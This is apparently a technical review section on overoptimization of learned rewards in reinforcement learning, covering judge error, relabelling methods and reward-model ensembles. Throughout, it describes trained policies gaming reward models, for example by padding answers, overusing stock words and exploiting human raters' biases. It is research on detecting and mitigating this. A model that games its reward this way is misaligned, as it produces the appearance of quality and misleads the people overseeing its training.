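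High agreement doesn't guarantee that a reward is useful for training, either. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes experiments with a small language model in which a perfectly accurate reward model led to worse results than less accurate ones. The perfectly accurate model ranked every pair correctly but gave the policy's outputs nearly the same score, which provided little signal for training.

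To find judge error, the designers need a measure that doesn't depend on the judge, such as human ratings or task success. If the learned reward has risen between an early and a late checkpoint, four outcomes are then possible.

| Judge, asked afresh | Outside measure | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the late policy | Better | Training is working |
| Prefers the early policy | Worse | Distillation error: the policy is exploiting the reward model |
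| Prefers the late policy | Worse | Judge error, missing information, or a problem with how rewards add up |
| Prefers the early policy | Better | The judge is wrong and the reward model didn't copy the mistake, or the outside measure is faulty |

If both the judge and the outside measure show a decline, new labels from the same judge should help. If only the outside measure shows one, the designers should check the prompt, the captions or the judge itself.

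An outside measure can improve while the judge's verdict worsens, because distillation can remove some of a judge's errors, as it did with the smallest PaLM 2 judge. The designers should still check the outside measure before trusting it over the judge, because it may be as faulty as the detector that accepted a hallucinated Oracle.

Human ratings can mislead in a similar way. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes work by Wen and colleagues in which training on human preferences created a "performance illusion", because the language model learned to exploit the biases of its human evaluators. Human ratings are also expensive. Lee and colleagues estimate that labels from a language model cost less than a tenth as much, so it makes sense to query the judge often and collect human ratings at a few important checkpoints.

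### Larger models as gold signals

Many researchers use a larger language model or reward model as the gold signal instead of people. *WARM* (Ramé et al., 2024) tested a way of combining several reward models for summarisation. Google's PaLM-L labelled the training pairs, and much smaller PaLM-XXS models learned from the labels. PaLM-L then compared the trained policies' summaries with those of other policies, reading each pair in both orders, and a mid-sized reward model, PaLM-XS, scored individual summaries.

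The PaLM-L comparisons are close to the fresh-query test, because the model that labelled the original pairs also judged the trained policies' outputs. PaLM-XS takes less compute to run and can score every checkpoint. PaLM-XS's scores collapsed as policies moved far from the starting model, which revealed overoptimization without any new queries to PaLM-L.

Ramé and colleagues also show why the baseline should come from held-out pairs. In an experiment with 25% of the training labels deliberately swapped, the reward models were right on about 90% of the training pairs with correct labels, 77% of held-out pairs from the same source, and 71% of pairs written by other policies. Accuracy is 19 points lower on the other policies' pairs than on the training pairs, but only about 6 points of that drop come from the change in who wrote the summaries. Those policies weren't trained against these reward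 models, so a policy that had learned to exploit the reward models could produce a larger drop.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a clearer case of overoptimization. Language models trained against small judges fine-tuned from Qwen3-1.7B all eventually earned very high rewards. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the gold signal. The gold score eventually dropped to a very low level when the small judges answered immediately, but it peaked higher and then declined less when they reasoned first.

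Sometimes an answer key can replace the gold model. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compares the reward with the correct answer for all 25,600 samples the policy produced in its runs. With the proposed reward, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps. A steady gap like this is a good result because, although the reward was slightly too low, the policy didn't learn to inflate it.

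### Detecting errors with a panel of judges

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used disagreement between models to look for judge error. They trained language models to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric (a list of criteria). A grader model marked which criteria each answer met, and these marks supplied the reward directly, without a distilled reward model. Every 25 training steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked answers to 300 test questions with the same rubrics.

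The researchers measured how many of the policy's new gains the panel rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here *w* is a criterion's weight in the rubric. *N* is 1 if the grader credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. *J* is 1 if all three panel members reject it, and 0 otherwise.

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The training reward kept rising while the panel's reward levelled off. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upward.

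A test before training would have made GPT-4o-mini look much safer. On the starting model's medical answers, it agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and wrongly credited only 10.3%. The 10.3% covers all criteria, while the exploitation rate covers only newly credited ones, so the two aren't directly comparable. But the policy is learning to get new credits, so a fresh-query test should include high-scoring outputs.

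Asking GPT-4o-mini to grade the same answers again would probably have produced mostly the same marks, so a fresh-query test would have missed these errors. HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, supported the panel's verdict. The HealthBench score of the policy trained with the weaker grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one policy in each condition, but they found a similar rise in the exploitation rate with two larger policies.

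The panel also found a problem that a better grader couldn't fix. After medical training with the stronger grader, panel members preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, with little penalty for errors or padding.

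This matches the case in which the judge rates outputs favorably but the outside measure gets worse. It also suggests that putting a different question to the same judge is an easy way to check for errors caused by the prompt. The second question can have its own bias, though. The prompt without a rubric included a conciseness score and an instruction to score a long answer with errors below a short, accurate one, and that wording may explain some of the reversal.

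### When the evaluator is related to the judge

If the judge that supplied the labels also evaluates the policy, a policy that exploits the judge's biases will appear to improve. Suppose the judge picks the answer with a confident closing sentence 70% of the time, although the sentence adds nothing. A policy that learns to add one will win 70% of comparisons without getting better.

| Study | Source of the training reward | Evaluator | Relationship |
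|---|---|---|---|
| Ramé and colleagues | Reward models distilled from PaLM-L | PaLM-L and a PaLM-XS reward model | Same model and same family |
| Ackermann and colleagues | Reward model distilled from GPT-4.1 Nano | GPT-4.1 Nano | Same model |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B, used directly | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 | One of three from the same company |
| Lee and colleagues | Reward model distilled from PaLM 2 | People | Independent |

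Using the same judge is the right choice for measuring distillation error, but it becomes a problem when researchers treat the result as a measure of quality. In the *WARM* experiments, PaLM-L preferred the best policy's summaries to the starting model's 99.8% of the time. People preferred the summaries from a similar system, built by Lee and colleagues, 71% of the time. The systems differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the evaluator, but the 99.8% figure is a poor guide to how often people would have preferred the *WARM* policy's summaries.

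Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation would have been ideal, but argue that PaLM-L's labelling method performs about as well as human labellers. This defence is reasonable for ordinary summaries, but training a policy on PaLM-L's preferences will push it towards summaries that PaLM-L overrates, and PaLM-L may be less accurate than usual on those.

Biases that an evaluator shares with the labeller tend to hide a decline, so a decline it does detect is more convincing than a gain. The collapse that the PaLM-XS model detected is good evidence of overoptimization even though the model is from the same family as the labeller, but a rising score from it would be much weaker evidence of improvement. For example, a gain measured by AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators did not appear in human ratings.

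Choosing an evaluator from another company helps, but different models can still make the same mistakes. Each member of the panel used by Mahmoud and colleagues agreed with the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. Measured against medical and science experts, the panel members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, a standard accuracy measure. The two comparisons used different answers and different measures, but they suggest that the models agree with each other more than with experts.

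GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger grader, scored about 80 on the same comparison, so the panel was hardly better at matching experts. Some of the credits the panel rejected in GPT-OSS-120B's runs may have been correct. The evidence against GPT-4o-mini is stronger because it scored only 75 to 76, its exploitation rate kept rising, and HealthBench performance also declined.

### A check without a second judge

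Querying three large models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a check that uses only the policy. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and generated ten answers to each question, then measured how likely the policy would be to write the same answers without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{average}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x, C)\right]$$

Here *x* is the question, *C* is the rubric, and *y* is an answer generated with the rubric. The logarithms are averages per token (a word or part of a word). The result is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to answer as if it had the rubric.

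In all four main runs, the correlation between Δ and the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other. With the weaker grader, Δ stopped improving partway through training, while the training reward kept rising until the end or close to it. Designers could therefore have used Δ to decide when to stop training without consulting the panel.

The method requires a policy that can follow written instructions, so it wouldn't work for Motif's NetHack agent. It also can't detect a bad rubric. With the stronger grader, Δ kept improving until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the starting model's answers when it judged without the rubric.

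## Relabelling and retraining during reinforcement learning

When a policy moves away from the outputs that the judge compared, designers can have the judge label the new outputs and retrain the reward model on those labels. Christiano and colleagues stopped their Pong agent from playing endless volleys by collecting comparisons throughout training. With a language-model judge, it is practical to do this every few thousand steps.

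In the invented summariser example from earlier, the reward model learned from summaries of one to three sentences that longer is better. Once the policy starts writing six-sentence summaries, the judge ranks them below four-sentence ones, and a retrained reward model can learn that quality peaks at four. This only works if the network can represent a peak. If it can only fit a straight line, retraining might flatten or reverse the slope, but couldn't make a middle length score highest. The correction also comes late, because the judge can't label bad summaries until the policy writes them.

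Relabelling corrects overrated outputs more reliably than underrated ones. Training pushes the policy toward outputs the reward model overrates, so they soon appear among the new pairs. The policy avoids outputs the reward model underrates, so the judge may never compare them. Relabelling therefore targets the errors that cause overoptimization, but the policy can still miss a good strategy throughout training.

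### ONI, a judge that labels while the agent plays

Motif's recordings came from agents trained on the game score, so the method needed a workable reward before it could produce one. Zheng and colleagues built ONI to remove this requirement by labelling only what its own agent encounters. Four processes run at the same time:

1. 480 copies of NetHack run in parallel, with the current policy choosing the actions.
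2. The main program collects the new experience and puts captions in a queue for labelling.
3. The judge, on a separate machine, labels captions from the queue, starting with the newest.
4. The main program trains the reward model on the labels received so far, while continuing to update the policy.

The agent never waits for the judge, so the judge labels at most about 0.04% of observations. The policy learns from batches of 4,096 steps, so there are fewer than two labels per update. Zheng and colleagues had the judge label the newest captions first for simplicity, and suggest that choosing captions by the reward model's uncertainty might work better.

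They tried three kinds of reward:

| Reward | Question to the judge | Reward for a caption | Caption without a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Is this caption helpful? | 1 if the judge called it helpful, otherwise 0 | Always 0 |
| Classifier | Is this caption helpful? | 1 if a network gives "helpful" a probability above 50%, otherwise 0 | Predicted by the network |
| Ranking | Which of two captions is better? | The network's normalised score, or 0 if it is below average | Predicted by the network |

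All three versions divide the reward by the number of times the caption has appeared in the episode, as Motif does. In the lookup and classifier versions, only extremely helpful messages count as "helpful" under the prompt. Disasters and dull moments therefore both get 0, and a few gold pieces can get 1, the same as a rare artifact.

Averaged over five seeds, the classifier matched Motif at maximising the game score and at reaching the staircases on the third and fourth levels. It did worse at finding the Oracle, but hallucinated Oracles count as successes on that task, so it didn't necessarily play worse. Without task reward, the classifier outperformed Motif on three of four measures of progress.

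The ranking reward, which most resembles Motif's, did not significantly outperform the classifier. Zheng and colleagues suggest that agents see too few kinds of message early in the game for finer distinctions to matter. This would also explain why the simple lookup came close to the classifier, since the same useful messages recur.

### How many labels ONI needed

Running the judge on four GPUs instead of one roughly doubled the number of labels but didn't significantly change performance. Zheng and colleagues suspect that many of the labels were redundant.

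When only 1% of the labels were kept, ONI's lookup version did much worse, while its classifier version performed about as well as before. At the labelling rate given earlier, 1% of a full run is about 8,000 labels. The performance of Motif's agents collapsed when only a few tens of thousands of pairs remained. The two results aren't directly comparable, but ONI had some advantages. Its labels described the agent's own experience, and the classifier version never labelled the same caption twice.

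A small judge was also sufficient when Zheng and colleagues reran Motif with Llama 3.1. Agents trained with the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter judges did not differ significantly on the score and Oracle tasks, whereas with Llama 2 the larger judge had led to better agents. The newer small model probably interprets these short messages well enough, and using it greatly reduces the compute needed for continual labelling.

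The choice of captions mattered more than their number. In one version of the ranking reward, pairs were drawn from a list that contained each distinct caption only once, and the agent failed to learn. The list grew to about 70,000 captions, so a random pair had about a 1 in 35,000 chance of including the blank caption, although most NetHack screens show no message. Even 500,000 pairs, the number Motif used, would have included it only about 14 times. Zheng and colleagues suspect that this made the reward for common captions unreliable. Sampling evenly from distinct captions would stop common ones from distorting the scores when the judge's preferences form a cycle, but this experiment suggests that it can do far more harm than good.

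ONI's lookup and classifier versions never query the judge again about a caption it has already labelled, so an early mistake in the lookup table lasts for the rest of the run.

ONI updates its ranking reward during training and Motif keeps its reward frozen, so comparing the two is fairly close to a test of updating. The updated reward didn't do better. There may have been nothing to correct, because a stronger NetHack agent still sees mostly the same messages. Updating may also have helped, with the gain offset because ONI began without Motif's recordings of competent play.

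### When a frozen reward failed in NetHack

Removing the count division changed the result. In a later study of language models as sources of reward, Klissarov and colleagues tried to use the judge to provide the same protection against loops. They showed it pairs of NetHack observation sequences instead of pairs of single observations, and changed the prompt to discourage repetition. The reward could then depend on what the agent had done before.

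The agent performed about as well as one with the count division when the judge labelled sequences during training. Performance collapsed when the labels came from a fixed dataset collected beforehand, and it was equally poor when the reward depended only on the current observation.

Klissarov and colleagues say that the frozen labels probably failed because the policy changed so often. A more specific explanation is that the recordings contained few of the loops that the new agent learned. A prompt against repetition has little effect if the judge is never given that kind of repetition to label. Labelling during training would give the judge examples of those loops.

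They also give a theoretical argument for updating the reward. They treat the learned reward as a heuristic *h*, a rough estimate of how much return the agent can still earn from a situation, and use it to replace part of the future reward. The resulting policy falls short of the best possible one by a sum of several terms, including a non-negative multiple of

$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \mathcal{D}^{\pi}}\left[h(s') - \tilde{V}^{*}(s')\right]$$

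where 𝒟^π is experience from the current policy and Ṽ\* is the best return available in the modified problem. The average covers the situations that the policy visits now, not those in the original dataset. A heuristic that was accurate on the original data can therefore become a poor guide as the policy changes, and the loss grows if it overrates the places where the policy has ended up.

The experiment is good evidence that fresh labels can matter for a game-playing agent, at least when nothing else prevents loops. But Klissarov and colleagues report only how well the agents performed, not whether the learned reward rose as play got worse, so we can't tell how much of the collapse was overoptimization and how much was a failure to learn in the first place.

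### Retraining from camera images

RL-VLM-F also starts without a dataset. The policy and the reward model both begin with random parameters, and training repeats the following cycle:

1. The policy acts, and the program stores the camera images and the rest of the experience.
2. After a fixed number of steps, the program draws random pairs of stored images.
3. The vision-language model describes each image and compares how well they achieve the goal.
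4. A second prompt includes that analysis and asks for a label: the first image, the second, or no clear difference.
5. The reward model trains on all the clear labels collected so far.
6. The new reward model recalculates the reward for all stored experience.

Wang and colleagues call the last step "relabelling", although it doesn't involve the judge. Their policy learns from both stored and new experience, so without this step it would keep learning from rewards that an outdated reward model had assigned. ONI doesn't need the step because its policy learns only from recent experience.

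The seven tasks were balancing a pole, opening a drawer, pushing a ball into a goal, sweeping a cube into a hole, folding a cloth, straightening a rope, and moving a glass of water without spilling it. On the drawer, ball and cube tasks, the researchers collected 40 comparisons every 4,000 steps, up to 20,000 in total. Cloth folding was the only task on which the learned reward fell short of the benchmark's own preferences. It was also the only one that used GPT-4V, whose usage quota limited the researchers to 500 queries. At 50 queries every 1,000 steps, the queries would have run out after 10,000 steps, and the reward would not have been updated in any training after that.

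When Wang and colleagues combined the analysis and labelling prompts into one, success fell on three of the four tasks they tested. They also trained reward models on direct scores between 0 and 1, using the same number of queries on the same schedule, and these did worse on every task than reward models trained on comparisons. Collecting new labels often doesn't help much when the labels carry so little information. On the drawer task, for example, most of the direct scores were 0, and the reward model probably learned to predict 0 for everything.

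Random sampling also means that new labels cover less of the policy's recent behaviour as training continues. If the program keeps every image, as the published algorithm implies, the latest round supplies only 1% of the images after 100 rounds. A random pair then has about a 2% chance of including one of them, so on average fewer than one of the 40 new comparisons would involve the policy's latest behaviour. Drawing half of the pairs from recent images would fix this without requiring more comparisons.

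Wang and colleagues didn't compare their system with one that stopped collecting labels partway through. A robot that starts out moving at random may never open the drawer, so early images alone might not show the judge a successful attempt. Later labels could have helped by covering more of the task, whether or not they also prevented the policy from exploiting the reward model.

### Scoring every response directly

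If designers retrained the reward model after every response and it copied the judge perfectly, the policy would always receive the judge's verdict. Using the judge directly is therefore the limiting case of relabelling, with no distillation error and no reward model to become outdated.

Lee and colleagues call their version of this direct-RLAIF, or d-RLAIF. They compared it with a policy trained on a reward model distilled from a judge of the same size. In side-by-side comparisons, people preferred the d-RLAIF summaries 60% of the time, or 56% after a correction for length. Lee and colleagues suggest that the d-RLAIF policy benefited from a reward that came directly from the judge and didn't become outdated as the policy changed.

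The comparison can't separate these two effects, and the rewards also differed in other ways. The small judge's strong position bias made the pairwise labels used to train the distilled reward less reliable, but it couldn't affect the direct reward, because there the judge rated one summary at a time.

The training pairs came from an existing dataset, and the two summaries in a pair often came from different models. The reward model may therefore have been a poor fit for the policy's summaries from the first step. That data mismatch would be different from staleness, which develops as the policy changes.

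The rewards also differed in scale. Lee and colleagues rescaled the direct scores to between −1 and 1, whereas a reward model's scores have no fixed range. Their standard setup used the same KL penalty weight for both, so one reward may have moved its policy further from the starting model than the other did.

Finally, people judged only one selected checkpoint from each run, which can hide a decline late in training, when staleness should do the most harm. The 60% result shows that direct scoring worked better in this setup, but it is weak evidence that staleness was the reason.

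A better test would keep the pairwise question and compare a frozen reward model with one retrained on the current policy's summaries. Lee and colleagues describe this retraining as time-consuming.

Direct scoring also did well in dialogue. People preferred the d-RLAIF assistant's replies to the starting model's 66% of the time, compared with 63% for the assistant trained on a reward distilled from the largest PaLM 2. The judge for d-RLAIF was a much smaller model, the same one that the policy started from.

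### Choosing what to label

ONI's results suggest that most extra labels are redundant, so it makes sense to request labels where the reward is most likely to be wrong. Researchers have tried several ways to find those cases.

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), the designers pause training, sample the agent's behaviour, and ask a language model in what situations the agent might fail. They then train a reward model on the language model's feedback and use that reward model to train the agent further. For example, an agent that has only seen mazes with the exit in the top right corner may have learned to go to that corner rather than to the exit. The language model could suggest moving the exit.

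In that example, the original reward was correct and the agent learned the wrong goal from it. But one could use the same approach on a distilled reward by asking the language model how an agent might score highly without playing well. Unlike ordinary relabelling, this could find a flaw before the policy does. It would miss any exploit the language model doesn't think of, and few people would have predicted the hallucinated Oracle.

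Preference VLM, the system that Ghosh and colleagues built for simulated robots, sends uncertain pairs to people and lets a vision-language model label the rest. Human labels can correct the model's errors, but people never see the pairs that the model labels wrongly with high confidence. For example, if the model is highly confident in a label that treats opening the wrong drawer as good progress, the system will accept that label.

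Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, search for exploits during training and penalise them without changing the reward model. In their system, called Dynalize, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's responses every five training steps. It also sees their scores and which responses training is reinforcing. If it finds an undesirable pattern that the reward model seems to favour, it writes a short description, and a smaller model then checks every new response for that pattern. The reward becomes

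$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5\,n(x,y)$$

where *n* is the number of current penalties that apply to the response. A habit that raises the reward model's score by more than 0.5 is still profitable, which may be why the most common ones became rarer but didn't disappear.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on two separate tasks, writing clinical counselling replies and writing short stories. The reward models learned from human preferences, including those of clinical psychologists, so the study isn't evidence about labels from a language-model judge. But it uses the same kind of Bradley-Terry reward model, with an external benchmark for each task as the gold signal.

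| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Average near the end | Learned reward near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, both policies overoptimized. About 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Like the stock phrases in *Constitutional AI*, these words are a problem only when they recur across many responses. Dynalize can detect this repetition because it processes many responses together.

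GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and gave the counselling scores in the table, which could have favoured Dynalize. But the result was similar when Kimi K3 gave the scores. The average near the end was then 3.59 without penalties and 4.05 with them.

### What a changing reward costs

A policy that trains on a changing reward has to keep unlearning what it learned from earlier rewards. In ONI's lookup version, a useful caption gives no reward until its label arrives, and then gives a reward of 1. The agent's estimates of future reward are wrong until they adjust to the change.

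ONI's ranking reward can change even when the raw scores don't. It subtracts a running average of the agent's scores and gives nothing for messages below that average. Suppose "The door opens." has a raw score of 2.1 and the average is 0.6, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The message earns 1.0 before the count division. If better play raises the average to 2.4, opening a door earns nothing, although the agent may still need to open doors to reach anything better. (These numbers are invented.)

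Changing the reward model during training also makes overoptimization harder to detect, since the learned reward may rise only because the new model gives higher scores. Designers can score outputs from early and late policy checkpoints with the same version of the reward model, and test each version's agreement with the judge separately. Saving every version takes little storage because the networks are small.

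A reward model retrained only on recent labels may also forget an old exploit once the policy has stopped using it. The policy can then return to the exploit, and the cycle may repeat. RL-VLM-F avoids this by keeping all its labels, but the newest ones then have less and less influence. After 100 rounds of 40 labels, each round makes up 1% of the total. Giving recent labels more weight while keeping some old ones is a reasonable compromise.

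Dynalize has a similar problem. It drops a penalty as soon as none of the sampled responses triggers it, which keeps the list of penalties short. But the reward model still rewards the behaviour, so further training could bring the behaviour back, and Dynalize would then have to detect it again.

Labelling also takes computing time throughout the run. ONI needs a second machine for the judge. In Dynalize, the smaller model has to check every response, about 100,000 over 200 training steps of 512 responses each. Checking everything may be practical for language models, but probably not for ONI's agent, which takes two billion steps.

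Relabelling's most serious limitation is that it doesn't correct the judge's errors. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the policy learned to exploit a weak grader that scored every answer directly, so an outdated distilled reward model could not have been the cause. If a distilled reward model already agrees closely with its judge, money for more labels would be better spent on a better judge or on human checks.

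### The closest tests of retraining

None of these papers isolates the effect of relabelling on overoptimization. The NetHack experiment without the count division changed whether labelling continued, but it didn't measure overoptimization. ONI and RL-VLM-F had no version in which the only difference was a frozen reward, and d-RLAIF changed the question put to the language model as well as the timing.

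Baldo and colleagues come closest to measuring what one round of retraining does. They used responses from the counselling run to build about 15,000 new pairs aimed at the exploits Dynalize had found. In each pair, the preferred response triggered no penalties and the other triggered at least one. They added these pairs to the roughly 30,000 original training examples, retrained the reward model, and trained a new policy on it.

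The policy overoptimized again. Its benchmark score rose and then fell while the learned reward kept rising. Most of the exploits were new, which suggests that retraining had removed many of the old ones. Accuracy on held-out pairs would not have predicted the overoptimization, since it was 78.5% for the original reward model and 78.6% for the retrained one.

This was a demanding test of retraining because the new pairs targeted known exploits and should have been more useful than random ones. But the test was limited, partly because no person labelled the pairs. A language model's verdicts on the penalties decided which response was better, and the preferred response also had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model. The new pairs therefore reinforced the old model's preferences, including any flaws that weren't on the list. The researchers also retrained only once, before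 the new policy started, so the reward model was frozen again while that policy could learn to exploit it.

To isolate the effect of labelling the current policy's outputs, researchers could train three policies from the same starting point. The first would use a frozen reward model. The second would use a reward model regularly retrained on extra labels for the original outputs, and the third would use one retrained on the same number of extra labels for the current policy's outputs. The second policy is needed because more labels of any kind can improve a reward model. Scoring the policies with an independent gold signal throughout training would show whether fresh labels prevented the decline in gold score, delayed it, or only changed the exploit that caused it.

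## Ensembles across seeds, judges and prompts

Relabelling corrects a reward model after the policy has begun to exploit it. An ensemble, a group of reward models that score the same output, is meant to make exploitation harder from the start. If only one member overrates summaries that end in a stray full stop, the combined score will overrate them less than that member does, but an error shared by every member will remain in the combined score.

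### How the members can differ

A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, such as a network's starting values and the order of its training data. Reward models for text usually start from a pretrained language model, so designers can vary the seed for both the pretraining and the later training on labels. They can also change the source of the labels.

| What differs | Mistakes that can differ | Mistakes the members still share |
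|---|---|---|
| Training seed | Accidents of data order and starting values | Those from the labels, the choice of pairs and the pretraining |
| Pretraining seed | Also habits picked up before training on labels | Those from the labels and the choice of pairs |
| Prompt | Misjudgments caused by one wording | The judge's general biases and gaps in its knowledge |
| Judge | Biases peculiar to one judge | Biases common to many judges, and anything the caption omits |

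Reward-model ensembles predate language-model judges. Christiano and colleagues averaged several reward models for simulated robots and Atari agents, as *WARM* points out. Most later evidence on ensembles and overoptimization comes from language models.

### Ways to combine them

The simplest combined score is the mean. More cautious choices are the median, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues compared the mean, the minimum and a penalised mean. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, give the formula for the penalised mean as

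$$\bar r - \alpha\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i - \bar r)^2$$

where *rᵢ* is the score from member *i*, *r̄* is the mean over all *k* members, and α sets the size of the penalty. The usual settings are five members and an α of 0.5, so the penalty is half the variance.

Suppose five reward models score three summaries of the same post (the scores are invented).

| Summary | Members' scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Penalised mean |
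|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Strange | 3.0, 0.2, 0.4, 2.2, 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Padded | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Two members overrate the strange summary so badly that its mean score is higher than the ordinary summary's. All three cautious rules rank it below the ordinary one. None of them helps with the padded summary, because all five members overrate it. The cautious rules would also reduce the reward for a summary that is good in an unfamiliar way, just as they do for the strange one.

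The median and the minimum make sense only if the members' scores have the same zero point, and Bradley-Terry training doesn't provide one. Adding a constant to a text reward model's scores for all responses to one prompt doesn't change its predictions. If one member scores two responses 5 and 4 while another scores them 0 and 1, the minimum is the second member's score for both responses. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's scores toward zero. Motif's messages have no prompts, so each member has only one constant to fix, and the normalisation step already fixes it.

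Designers can also produce a single reward model, either by averaging the members' parameters or by training one model on labels pooled from several judges or prompts, as AlpacaFarm did with its 13 simulated annotators. A single model takes less compute to run during reinforcement learning than an ensemble, but it has no members whose disagreement could serve as a warning.

### Why more members stop helping

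Suppose each of *k* members has an error with variance *s*², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The variance of the mean error is the sum of *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances, divided by *k*²:

$$\frac{k\,s^2 + k(k-1)\,\rho s^2}{k^2} = s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Each member's error behaves like the sum of a shared part with variance ρ*s*² and a private part with variance (1 − ρ)*s*². Averaging the members reduces only the private part.

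| Correlation between members | Variance left with 2 members | With 5 | With infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 60% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 92% | 90% |

At a correlation of 0.5, five members leave 60% of the variance, and adding any number of further members can't bring it below 50%.

A harder search during training can cancel this benefit. In the earlier example of equally good responses, choosing from 1,000 instead of 100 raised the winner's average error from about 2.5 standard deviations to 3.2. Averaging five members whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 reduces the standard deviation of the error to 77% of a single model's, so choosing from 1,000 responses with this ensemble inflates the winner's score about as much as choosing from 100 with a single model.

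The formula describes distillation error. If one judge labelled all the data, the judge's own error is the same for every ensemble member, so adding seeds cannot reduce it. Perfect copies of the judge would agree completely and reproduce all its consistent mistakes.

### Changing only the seed

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much reward models vary across seeds, using human preference labels for summaries and assistant replies. At each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five copies of the T5 language model that differed only in their seeds. They then trained each copy five times on each task's labels, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

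The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out pairs. The largest summary models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate each other's choices, so their errors were more alike.

The researchers then built ensembles of five. For best-of-*n* sampling with the largest summary models, the mean score led to these win rates against the starting model:

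| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five training seeds | 87.3% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

A larger T5 reward model, trained on the same human labels, judged which responses won. Its scores for the policy often fell during reinforcement learning when the reward came from a single model, and in many cases when it came from an ensemble of models with five different training seeds. When the ensemble used five different pretraining seeds, the scores fell only if its members were the smallest size. Scores from PaLM 2, which had not been trained on those labels, declined more than the larger reward model's, so some of the ensemble members' mistakes were probably shared by all the models trained on the same data.

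Coste and colleagues, who used labels from a simulated "true" reward, had been more optimistic about ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute part of their less optimistic conclusion to using real human preferences. They also found little difference between the ways of combining scores, though the mean was usually best or close to it and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives.

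Some exploits worked on every member of the ensemble. In the labelled data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected assistant replies were in a list format. After reinforcement learning, the share rose to about half for policies trained on three of the five members and for the policy trained on the whole ensemble. When a summarization model was trained on the ensemble's reward, its summaries doubled in length and copied passages about twice as long from the original post.

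Eisenstein and colleagues explain this with an older finding about ensembles. Members tend to disagree about cases near the boundary between good and bad, but they can all extrapolate the same way far from their training data. The correlation between errors in the formula can therefore rise toward 1 as the policy moves away from the labelled outputs, which is when designers most need the members to disagree.

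### Averaging the weights

Running five large reward models takes five times the memory and computation of running one. Ramé and colleagues avoided this by averaging the models' parameters into one network. Their preference labels came from a language model, PaLM-L. They trained ten reward models from the same pretrained network, varying the data order, learning rate, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and starting checkpoint. They then ranked the ten by accuracy and averaged the best two, the best six or all ten.

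Parameter averaging works only because the ensemble members share pretraining, which keeps their weights similar enough to average. It fails for networks trained from scratch, even with the same random initialization, so it would not work for a reward network like Motif's, which has no pretraining. But that network is small, so running several copies and averaging their scores would be practical.

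Averaging two members changed accuracy on summaries from other policies by less than one percentage point. The effect on trained policies was much larger. PaLM-L preferred summaries from a policy trained with the six-member average to those from a policy trained with the best single reward model 79.4% of the time. Averaging more members also delayed the collapse in the control model's score during training. Ten members delayed it longer than six but didn't raise the peak score, possibly because the last four were less accurate.

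The comparison with an ordinary ensemble is less clear because the ensemble had only two members, to save computation. The fair comparison is with the two-member weight average, which also did better than the ensemble. When 25% of the training labels were swapped, the weight average learned fewer of the wrong labels than the ensemble did.

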